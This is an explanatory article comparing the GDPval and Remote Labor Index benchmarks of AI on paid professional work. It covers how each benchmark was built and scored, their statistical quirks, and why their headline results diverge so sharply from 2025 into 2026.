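# Why evaluations built from real paid work disagree about what AI can do

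## Two tests of AI on professional work and their opposite results

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. For years the best-known benchmarks resembled school exams. MMLU, for example, consists of questions in dozens of subjects. Others tested programming, such as SWE-Bench, in which a model has to fix a reported bug in a real software project.

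Scores on both kinds of test climbed fast. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later test in the same line, the best model had reached 99.4% by October 2026, according to the leaderboards of Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. But high scores left open whether a model could do work that somebody would pay for. An exam question comes with everything the candidate needs, and a program can mark the answer, whereas a financial analyst has to read a folder of documents, decide which figures matter and produce a spreadsheet that a colleague can use, with no answer key to check it against. Fixing bugs is paid work, but only one kind of it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier tests with the jobs on a freelance marketplace and found that the tests clustered in software, web research and writing, while the jobs were far more varied and included design, marketing,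 administration, and audio and video production.

In 2025 several groups began to build benchmarks from paid jobs. In February OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released SWE-Lancer, a set of over 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork with $1 million in total payouts. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) notes that the leading models failed at most of them. In September OpenAI released GDPval, which covers 44 occupations from lawyers to nurses and takes its name from gross domestic product. In October Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released the Remote Labor Index, or RLI, which consists of 240 projects, most of them past freelance jobs. Both GDPval and RLI were presented as measures of economically valuable work, but they produced opposite results.

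### The vocabulary, with a floor plan as the example

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an ordinary RLI project. A client has a scanned plan of a property from the land register, some photographs of the site and a set of measurements, and wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, a few options for arranging the furniture, and realistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom.

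The written description of this job is the *brief*, and the scan, photographs and measurements are its input files. The *deliverable* is the finished set of files the client asked for. A human professional has already done the job, and that person's version is the *reference deliverable*. Graders compare the AI's version with it.

The job needs an *agent* rather than a chatbot that replies once and stops. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop software. Here, it opens the scan, draws the walls, looks at the result and corrects it. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to work. The same model can produce very different floor plans in two scaffolds, for example because only one of them includes a proper drawing program.

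A *rubric* is a list of separate requirements against which a grader scores the deliverable. For the floor plan, it might include a dimension on every wall, door widths that match the measurements, and at least two furniture layouts. Tests of this kind often use rubrics, but both headline figures from 2025 come instead from people who compared two whole deliverables, one made by a human and one by an AI.

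### 47.6% and 2.5%

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited graders for *GDPval* from the same occupations as the tasks. Each grader saw the request and its accompanying files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, its win-or-tie rate.

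Each model produced three deliverables for each of 220 tasks, and three graders judged each deliverable, which makes nine comparisons per task and nearly 2,000 per model. The 47.6% is therefore a share of comparisons, not the share of tasks the model can do, much less the share of a lawyer's or a nurse's job. A loss means only that the grader preferred the human's version, so the model's version may have been usable or very poor.

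RLI's automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A project passes if evaluators decide that the AI's deliverable satisfies the brief at least as well as the reference deliverable and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. There is no partial credit, so a nearly finished animation fails just as an empty folder does.

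The two measures are defined similarly, since each gives the share of cases in which the AI at least equals a human professional. RLI adds the condition about the client. A nineteenfold difference is therefore odd, and differences between the models do not explain it. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, was included in both tests. It came second on GDPval, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists its automation rate as 1.67%.

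The best scores on both tests have since risen. GDPval's best win-or-tie rate was 74% in February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's later launch announcements are little help in updating that figure, because *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only relative ratings from an outside version of the test and *GPT-6 Astra* has no GDPval figure in its results tables. RLI's best automation rate rose to 15.8% in July 2026, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 21.25% on the Scale Labs leaderboard.

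### Reception in 2025

The press treated each number as a measure of how well AI does office work in general. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), published the day GDPval was released, reported that the leading models were approaching parity with professionals on many tasks and that gains were accelerating. Gizmodo described the top models as approaching the quality of human experts. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* focused on how the models ranked and on the embarrassment for a company whose own study had put a competitor first.

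By contrast, United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* called RLI a "reality check" and said that AI agents "fail at 97%" of real remote work. This framing came partly from RLI's publishers. In its own account of the results, Scale AI reported a "97.5% failure rate" and concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. It also compared the $1,720 that Manus would have earned with the $143,991 that the human freelancers made on the same projects.

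Both publishers qualified their main claims further down the page. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) claimed that models could complete the tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but added that this counted only the model's running time and fees, not the human work of checking, redoing and integrating the results. It also conceded that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. Scale AI considered AI's successes as informative as its failures, because they placed AI at a professional level on some kinds of creative work.

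Although their figures were far apart, the two companies made much the same forecast, that in the near term AI would assist workers more than replace them. They disagreed about which part of the work it would take, so a manager who read both announcements would have gotten contradictory advice about what to delegate. OpenAI expected models to handle routine, well-specified tasks and leave people the creative parts. In Scale AI's results, agents did best at making things from scratch, such as logos and sound effects, and did badly on jobs that required careful editing or had a precise brief with many steps.

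Mazeika and colleagues knew of GDPval when they published and saw no contradiction between its results and their own. They read it as evidence of near-parity on particular kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They thought it showed a large potential for assisting workers but could not measure whether an AI can carry a whole project from brief to delivery. That may be right, but it does not explain why whole projects are so much harder.

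### Two explanations for a wider puzzle

The disagreement bears on an older question, why AI's effect on the economy has seemed small beside its test scores. The *measurement-error explanation* is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. Mazeika and colleagues start from a similar doubt, because it was unclear how much economic value had come with models' rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The *diffusion-lag explanation* is that AI can do the work but organisations are slow to adopt it. Patwardhan and colleagues lean this way when they justify GDPval. They argue that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first, so a direct test of ability gives earlier notice than adoption statistics. A firm that reorganised itself around AI tomorrow would pull ahead of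 its competitors if slow adoption is the obstacle, but would gain less than the scores suggest if the benchmarks are at fault. Both explanations can hold at once, in different proportions for different kinds of work. However, slow adoption cannot explain a low score on RLI, since an agent can attempt a project without any organisation adopting it.

### How the two tests differ

GDPval and RLI differ in nearly every design choice. Brand and Burnham compare several of these choices, and the benchmarks' own papers describe most of the others.

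| | GDPval, as in Patwardhan and colleagues | RLI, as in Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors; mostly research and writing, by Brand and Burnham's description | 23 categories of freelance work, with much design, 3D modelling, video and audio |
| Origin | Tasks that experienced professionals wrote, drawing on their own work | Mostly past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers as samples |
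| Specification | Full context in the request and its files | Brief and input files from the professional who did the job, after a review for completeness |
| Length for a human | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average; median 11.5 |
| Files to produce | Largely documents, slides and spreadsheets | Dozens of formats, including 3D models, technical drawings and video |
| Tools in the first round | Web search and a code interpreter for OpenAI's models; the ordinary Claude app for Claude | A command line or a simulated desktop, with image, speech and video generators and a $30 limit per project, according to Scale Labs |
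| Judging | Experts in the occupation rank unlabelled deliverables; ties count in the AI's favour | Evaluators compare the AI's work with the reference deliverable and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it |

In both tests, the AI gets a single attempt from a fixed set of instructions. It cannot ask the client to clarify anything vague, and it gets no comments on a first draft.

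## How GDPval was built and what it found

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks in stages, from national statistics down to individual pieces of work. They first selected every sector that produced more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional and technical services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. Together they make up about three quarters of the economy.

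### From sectors to occupations

In each sector, the researchers looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Total wages are the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so a modestly paid occupation can qualify if it employs enough people. The list includes lawyers and financial managers, but also order clerks, recreation workers and concierges. The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector where the most people do that job, which puts customer service representatives under finance and private detectives under retail. Retail supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44.

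The rule for "mostly on a computer" relies on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks jobs into tasks and rates each task for frequency, importance and relevance. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not. They divided each of the three ratings by its maximum and used the average of the results as the task's weight. An occupation passed if its digital tasks carried at least 60% of the total weight. As a check, the researchers compared these digital shares with an established measure of job content by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks also involved more analytical work and less manual work.

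The 60 percent threshold is lenient enough to include registered nurses, pharmacists and police supervisors, who all do part of their work away from a screen. GDPval tests only the part of these jobs that produces a file. A high score for nursing would mean that a model writes good care plans, which is only part of what a nurse does.

GDPval's score also gives every occupation equal weight, although the name suggests weighting by economic value. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but both occupations contribute the same number of tasks.

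### The experts and their tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation; the average was 14. Applicants went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks to the full set. Their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Boeing, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Justice.

Each expert drew on their own work to write a task with two parts, a request (often with reference files) and the finished deliverable. According to OpenAI, some deliverables are actual work products, but others are similar pieces that the experts made for the evaluation. The same expert wrote the request and produced the deliverable, and so knew better than any model what the request meant. This probably makes the expert's deliverable harder to beat than one from a randomly chosen colleague.

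OpenAI's models then screened every task for obvious faults, such as missing files or a job that would take five minutes, but the expert who wrote it could overrule them. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Next, someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical and whether another professional could complete it with the context provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Tasks had at least three human reviews and five on average. Most reviewers had started as task writers.

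The second of these reviews affects what kind of work is in the test. Even a task typical of the job fails if it depends on knowing how one particular office does things, because a stranger could not complete it.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores in the 2025 paper come from this public set. Experts gave these tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness and 3.3 for difficulty. Patwardhan and colleagues count 1,470 O*NET tasks across the occupations, and the public set includes only 208 of them, about 14%. It covers more of the broader categories, with 26 of 41 general work activities.

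### One task from request to deliverable

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the public tasks, a compliance job. The model is asked to act as a federal grant manager and write a "Federal Applicant Risk Assessment Tool", a document for reviewers to use when assessing grant applications. The tool has to work for every type of applicant. The request names the Uniform Guidance, the federal regulation on grants, as an outside source, but neither it nor any other file is attached. About a third of the tasks in GDPval likewise have no input files.

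A model therefore has to recall the regulation or look it up, decide which topics matter, write questions about them, cite the relevant rules, and produce a document a reviewer could use. It also has to notice a small exception that the request makes for conflicts of interest.

Each task ended when the model submitted the document. Graders then spent an average of over an hour on each blind comparison and had to explain their rankings.

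The task also has a 54-point rubric, with items on headings, length, topics and citations. Hua and colleagues found two faults in it. It has no item on whether the tool works for all types of applicant, and it requires a yes/no question on every topic, although the request makes an exception for conflicts of interest. A model that followed the request exactly could therefore lose a point. An expert who reads the whole document might notice both faults, so the rankings are better evidence than rubric scores would be.

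### The results in 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 39.0%. OpenAI's older models o3 and o4-mini reached 35.2% and 29.1%, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, reached 12.5%, so OpenAI's best score had tripled in little more than a year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also scored below GPT-5. In government, retail and wholesale, the strongest models were close to the experts, while in some other sectors every model did badly.

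The graders' explanations give some idea of why the human's work usually won. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted them by the main reason the AI lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, though GPT-5 and Grok did so less than the others.

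Claude's strength was appearance, such as the layout of slides and documents, and GPT-5's was accuracy. If graders had cared only about whether the content was right, GPT-5 might well have finished first and Claude second. The best score in 2025 was therefore partly a score for presentation, which isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, since clients do care how a report looks.

A loss could also be mild. Other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. They called about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic (for example, insulting a customer or making a wrong diagnosis). In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. They found the rest, just under half, acceptable but weaker than the human's.

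GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unusable, then about 18% of its output was unusable. Assuming that its wins and ties were usable, roughly 80% of its GDPval output was good enough to use. The same deliverables could therefore have produced a headline score of 39% or about 80%, depending on whether the model had to at least match the expert or only produce usable work.

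### What score would mean parity

Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score more than 50%. Such a model wins as often as it loses. If *t* is the share of ties, wins and losses each make up (1 − *t*)/2, and the win-or-tie rate is

(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = 50% + *t*/2.

With no ties, parity is at 50%. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, it is at 60%.

GPT-5 rarely tied with the experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5 won 35.5% of comparisons outright and won or tied 38.8%, so 3.3% were ties. At that tie rate, a model that won as often as it lost would have a win-or-tie rate of just under 52%. If Claude Opus 4.1 tied about as often, its 47.6% was about four points below parity with the experts, slightly further than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

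The correction is much larger for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It won 49.8% of comparisons and tied 21.1%, for a win-or-tie rate of 70.9%. With that many ties, a model equal to the experts would have scored about 60.6%, well below GPT-5.2. OpenAI also reports a version of the comparison without ties, in which a model equal to the experts would score exactly 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 61.0% on that version, and GPT-5 scored 37.1%. On either measure, OpenAI had grounds for calling GPT-5.2 its first model at or above the level of human experts on this test.

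The headline win-or-tie rate exaggerates how fast the models improved. It rose by 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but ties account for nearly 18 of them. The model's work may have become hard to tell apart from the human's, and graders may also have become more willing to call a tie. The version without ties avoids this problem and shows a rise of 24 points, still a very large change for four months.

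### Scores since 2025

OpenAI published higher scores in spring 2026, first for GPT-5.4 and then for GPT-5.5 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). The 74% that Brand and Burnham gave as the best result in February matches the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2 for difficult questions.

| Model | Announcement with the score | Win-or-tie rate | Pro version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 70.9% | 74.1% |
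| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 70.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 80.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 67.3% | – |

Patwardhan and colleagues suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of strong models once AI caught up, so that the evaluation could measure further progress. But OpenAI's launch announcements still compare models with human professionals.

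Other test conditions also changed between models. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 had tools that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran it at the highest reasoning effort (the amount of computation a model spends before it answers) available there. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher setting than GPT-5.2. Such differences can matter. In the original study, a better prompt and some changes to the scaffold raised GPT-5's score by about five points. The differences are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 39% to 85%, but they make it hard to say how much of the gain from one model to the next is due to the model itself.

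Human experts graded GPT-5.2's work, but OpenAI does not say whether people or an automated grader judged GPT-5.5's. The automated grader released with GDPval agreed with experts somewhat less often than experts agreed with one another. OpenAI also does not say which kind of grader scored Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or describe the tools those two models had.

In 2025 OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 additional training to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. Such training is a legitimate way to make models better at work like producing spreadsheets. But rising scores since then may partly reflect practice on tasks with clear requests and tidy files, which would make them weaker evidence of progress on messier work. The public tasks have also been available to every developer since September 2025.

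By April 2026, GDPval had little room left to measure improvement. GPT-5.5 scored only two points higher than GPT-5.4, and the Pro versions of both models scored slightly below the standard ones. Some of the remaining losses probably reflect differences in taste, since a second expert often reversed the first one's verdict on GPT-5.

OpenAI's published tables on professional work for GPT-6 Astra cover automation tasks, computer-aided design, and internal tests of design and data science, but include no GDPval score. It is unclear whether OpenAI has scored the later GPT-6.2 on GDPval. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is therefore the latest score that can safely be compared with the original 47.6%, but that model dates from the spring and is well behind the best of late 2026.

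### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues call the dataset a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work. They left out physical work, as well as computer tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, access to personal data, proprietary software, or communication between people. Those tasks would take up much of the week for many office workers. The remaining tasks are precisely specified, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the requests and left out context. GDPval's tasks also start after someone has decided what to produce. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write.

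Hua and colleagues examine coverage more systematically by asking four things about any benchmark of this kind: which activity it represents, under what conditions, what the next person in the workflow needs to receive, and which part of that the score covers. They consider job titles too broad to identify the activity, because one occupation contains many activities and the same activity occurs in many occupations. Instead, they used O*NET's task descriptions to derive 18 general activities, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping. The grant task counts as design because it ends with a new document. Inspecting applications with that document and recording the results would be separate activities, which GDPval does not test here.

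Hua and colleagues then sort what the score misses into two groups. If the task or the benchmark's own claims require something that nobody scores, the benchmark has an evaluation gap. If only the wider workflow requires it, the omission marks a boundary on what the score means. In real grant work, somebody has to approve the risk tool, file it and keep a record for auditors. GDPval did not require these steps, so they do not count the omission as a defect. They conclude that the score supports claims about the quality of single deliverables, but does not show that a model could run a grant review. They add that claims about a whole occupation would need further sampling, because there are only five public tasks per occupation.

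This criticism of GDPval is fairly mild, and OpenAI had already conceded much of it. The more specific complaint, about the rubric, is based on one task out of 220, so we can't tell from it how common such faults are. The complaint also doesn't affect the headline scores that came from experts' rankings.

The same method revealed a more serious problem in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering work that relies on automatic tests. One of its tasks asks for a script that uploads a file of user records to online storage. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first record, and one scrambled all the email addresses. All three scripts passed all six tests. The researchers then read the test code for the 25 public tasks in the same category and concluded that a program could deliver wrong or altered data and still pass in 13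 of them. Benchmarks with this weakness overstate ability, as the measurement-error explanation supposes. GDPval is less exposed to this problem as long as experts open the files and read them, which is another reason it matters who graded the later models.

However, GDPval's omissions cannot fully explain the gap between its results and RLI's. RLI's projects leave out much of the same office context, because a freelancer also works from outside the client's organisation, with a brief, some files and little knowledge of how it is run. Agents still failed nearly all of these projects in 2025.

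## How the Remote Labor Index was built and what it found

For GDPval, OpenAI started from national statistics and paid experts to write tasks. Mazeika and colleagues instead built RLI by buying work that freelancers on Upwork had already done. Scale AI's reason was that freelance projects show most clearly what an agent can do on its own, because they are self-contained and come with a brief, a price and a deliverable.

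The researchers used Upwork's list of services, which sorts freelance work into 12 broad groups and 64 categories, from logo design to bookkeeping. They had considered O*NET, the occupational database behind GDPval, but found it unsuitable. Even its most detailed activities, such as retrieving information from electronic sources, occur in almost any office job, so a benchmark can cover many of them without covering many kinds of work. The same objection applies to GDPval's coverage of 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities.

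### From 64 categories to 240 projects

The researchers first dropped the categories that did not suit a standardised test, which left 43. (An appendix gives 45, and its list of exclusions leaves 46.) They posted a job on Upwork for each remaining category and recruited 358 freelancers with verified accounts to sell samples of their past work. They paid between $15 and $200 per sample, $41 on average, and required the freelancers to confirm that they had the right to sell the work.

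These freelancers were experienced, with an average of 89 earlier jobs and 2,341 hours of work on Upwork, but they were not an elite group like GDPval's experts. Their average earnings of $23,364 come to about $10 an hour. Pay on Upwork depends heavily on where people live, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean poor work. Still, it seems unlikely that AI did worse on RLI than on GDPval because it was compared with more skilled people.

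The freelancers supplied 550 projects. Reviewers checked each one for completeness and asked for anything missing, including sharper copies of blurry images. They hid clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They arranged every brief under three headings (the work, the material provided and the deliverables) and kept the client's wording where they could. They threw out projects that required conversation with a client or had files they could not display. After several rounds, 207 projects remained.

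Another seven projects came from freelancers whom the researchers hired to supply rarer kinds of work or to make something to order. The researchers also found 33 high-quality pieces online, whose creators gave permission and supplied a time and a price. Together with the larger group of projects, these add up to 247, and the paper does not explain why the final set has 240.

The 33 online pieces may make the test harder, because the researchers picked them for their quality, but they cannot have changed the 2025 result much. Even if Manus, the best agent, failed all of them, leaving them out would raise its automation rate only from 2.5% to 2.9%.

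The final projects fall into 23 of Upwork's categories, so about 20 of the eligible categories have no project, including bookkeeping, financial planning and proofreading. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering "slightly shifted" the mix of projects but call it highly representative, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of nearly half the eligible categories. To their credit, they did not exclude individual projects because an AI could already do them, which would have kept the score low by design, but they did make that kind of decision about whole categories.

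### How the exclusions could bias the score

Some of the exclusions removed only work that must be done in person, such as local photography, so they do not distort a measure of remote work. Others removed work that people do remotely, which could raise or lower the score.

The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires interaction with a client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. This probably makes AI look better than it would in the whole market, because a tutor has to notice when a pupil is confused and change course. But the index also excludes customer service, much of which consists of answering routine questions in writing. Language models do this comparatively well, so leaving it out may have lowered the score.

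Evaluators also had to be able to judge the result on the spot. That excludes search engine optimisation, which means getting a website to appear higher in search results, because its effect takes time to show. It is hard to say which way this biases the score, because an agent can easily produce the web pages, but nobody knows whether they would attract more visitors than a specialist's.

The need to display the deliverable had a larger effect. Evaluators view the files in a web-based viewer, which opens dozens of formats but cannot run every kind of software. The researchers therefore excluded desktop apps, mobile apps and back-end development, which is work on the server side of a website. Brand and Burnham think this may be the most notable selection rule, because it tilts RLI towards work that people can judge by eye or ear. The rule probably lowered the score, since programming was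 already one of AI's best skills.

The most direct bias comes from excluding most writing categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of its projects, so including them would have added little information. They also excluded business writing and marketing copy, which made three of Upwork's four writing categories ineligible. These exclusions are sensible for a test meant to track progress over years, but they mean the automation rate doesn't estimate how much freelance work AI can do.

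A made-up example gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose that writing accounts for a tenth of freelance projects and that the best agent of 2025 would have passed half of them. Its overall rate would then have been

0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 7.3%,

nearly three times the published figure. When an agent fails almost everything else, even a small category that it handles well can dominate the total. The exclusion thus accounts for some of the difference from GDPval, whose tasks are mostly research and writing. It doesn't account for most of it, since 7% is still a long way from 47.6%.

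### One project from brief to deliverable

Ten of the 240 projects are public. The Center for AI Safety's *rli-public-set* has a folder for each one, with the brief, the input files and the human deliverable. In one project, a client launching a new design of earbuds wants five short 3D animations to market it.

The brief asks for clips that show the earbuds' soft silicone tips, a stem that swaps out when its battery runs down, a sleek charging case, and the left and right markings. The client supplies three pictures of the earbuds from different angles, one of the replaceable battery and one of the case. The deliverables are five video clips and the 3D models in a format that other design software can open.

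The animator first builds a 3D model of the earbuds from flat pictures, working out the surfaces that no picture shows. The stem has to be a separate part so that it can slide out. The animator then chooses materials, lighting and camera movements so that each clip shows its feature clearly. The brief specifies "high-quality" and "engaging" clips but leaves most of these decisions to the animator. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the project, according to Brand and Burnham, which makes it one of the longest public projects.

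An agent receives the same brief and pictures, a list of the formats the viewer supports, and an instruction not to ask questions. It saves its files in an output folder, and evaluators compare them with the freelancer's. GPT-5 attempted this project in 2025 and failed.

Manus, by contrast, successfully made two Halloween ads for Facebook, which had to combine the client's recipe photos with a few lines about a sale and a discount code. An image generator can do most of that in one step, whereas in the earbuds project, a mistake in the 3D model shows up in every clip that uses it.

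### The results in October 2025

The six agents in the first round each passed between two and six projects. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the Elo scores measure how each agent's work compared with the others'.

| Agent | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 |
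| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 |
| Human professionals | – | – | 1,000 |

Scale Labs says that only the 230 private projects count towards the leaderboard, but the percentages on the leaderboard fit fractions of 240, not 230, so the ten public projects seem to count too. A developer could train a model on those ten, but this would raise its score by at most about four percentage points.

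The best agent passed only four more projects than the worst, so the automation rates are almost useless for ranking the agents. The rates also don't capture any progress that falls short of a pass.

Mazeika and colleagues added the Elo scores, a type of rating familiar from chess, to capture such partial progress. Evaluators saw two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the human's as a guide, and decided which was closer to something a client would accept. If both were already acceptable, the better one won. The researchers compared every pair of agents on at least ten projects, and typically about 25. They then calculated the ratings that best fitted all the verdicts, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000 and a difference of 400 points set to mean odds of ten to one. The chance that agent A's work beats agent B's is therefore

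1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings.

Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed nearly every project, but Manus produced better work. It was 98 points ahead, so evaluators should prefer its work about 64% of the time. The evaluators' verdicts were fairly consistent. Two evaluators picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, although they often disagreed about whether to call a tie.

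The Elo ratings are less reliable for measuring how far agents are from human work. Manus was 491 points behind the professionals. By the same formula, that gap implies about a 5.6% chance of beating them, more than twice the 2.5% that evaluators found. One scale cannot fit every comparison exactly, so converting a later agent's Elo score into an automation rate would be a mistake.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the ratings that AI was making steady progress and that newer models generally ranked higher. The ratings of the six 2025 agents are weak evidence for this. Manus ranked first, although it produced most of its deliverables in June, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. ChatGPT agent, released in July, was rated above GPT-5, released in August. The automation rates from 2026 are much better evidence of progress.

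### The rise in 2026

Scores barely changed for some months. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, GPT-5.2 passed six projects, the same number as Manus. Claude Opus 4.5 passed nine, and Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Cowork product, passed ten. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models, all higher than any previous result. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, passing 38 projects.

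| Agent | Published | Projects passed | Automation rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 10 | 4.17% | 2–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% | 4–10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% | 5–13% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 12–21% |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best automation rate rose more than sixfold. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the agents tested in July also had much more time and software than those of 2025, and a second agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5 still failed on about 84% of the projects.

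The press also reports Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a figure from the first version of the Center for AI Safety's announcement. Clark (2026) gave it in *Import AI 464* in early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had tested the model on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

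Both percentages correspond to 35 passes, out of 218 projects (16.1%) and out of 240 (14.6%). The final 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240. If the earlier verdicts stood, Fable 5 passed three of the 22 projects added later, or about 14%, so the missing projects were about as hard for it as the others. This fits a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), which says the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

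Neither Scale Labs nor the Center for AI Safety seems to have published RLI scores for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. The closest available evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that neither met the standard expected of an employee. This result doesn't show what they would score on the RLI's freelance projects, but it makes a score near 100% seem unlikely.

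### How precise the figures are

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for automation rates. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's method, a standard formula that works well for percentages close to zero. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* projects, the interval runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence and *n* = 240. For Manus, this gives roughly 1% to 5%. Chance in the selection of projects therefore can't explain the gap between RLI and GDPval, because the top of that range is still only about a tenth of 47.6%.

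The intervals are less useful for comparing two agents, because all the agents attempted the same projects. The comparison depends on how many projects each agent passed that the other failed. The leaderboard does not show this, but the totals limit the possibilities. Claude Opus 4.8 passed five more projects than GPT-5.5. In the case most favourable to Opus, it passed everything that GPT-5.5 passed and five more. Even then, two equally good agents would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in 16, so the order of these two could be luck. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, 38 projects to 20, is more secure. Even if the two had no successes in common, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

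These intervals treat the 240 projects as a random sample from a larger pool of similar work. They account for chance variation in which projects were sampled, but not for the exclusion of writing and apps, mistakes by evaluators, or the possibility that an agent would do better or worse on a second attempt. RLI is therefore a much less certain estimate of how much of the whole freelance market AI could handle than the intervals suggest.

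### The same models on both tests

By 2026, three generations of OpenAI models had scores on both tests, which allows a better comparison than the two headline figures from 2025. GPT-5 had a win-or-tie rate of 39% on GDPval and passed four RLI projects. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% on GDPval, above the level of the human experts, but passed only six RLI projects and failed more than 97% of them. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% and passed 15. The gap between the two tests therefore did not close when AI reached human level on GDPval.

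Percentage points exaggerate the contrast, however, because the models started far lower on RLI than on GDPval, and even a large improvement in the odds of success adds few points to a score near zero. GPT-5 failed 59 RLI projects for each one it passed and GPT-5.5 failed 15, so the odds of success improved about fourfold. The odds of a win or tie on GDPval improved about ninefold between the same two models. The RLI estimate depends on only four successes by GPT-5.

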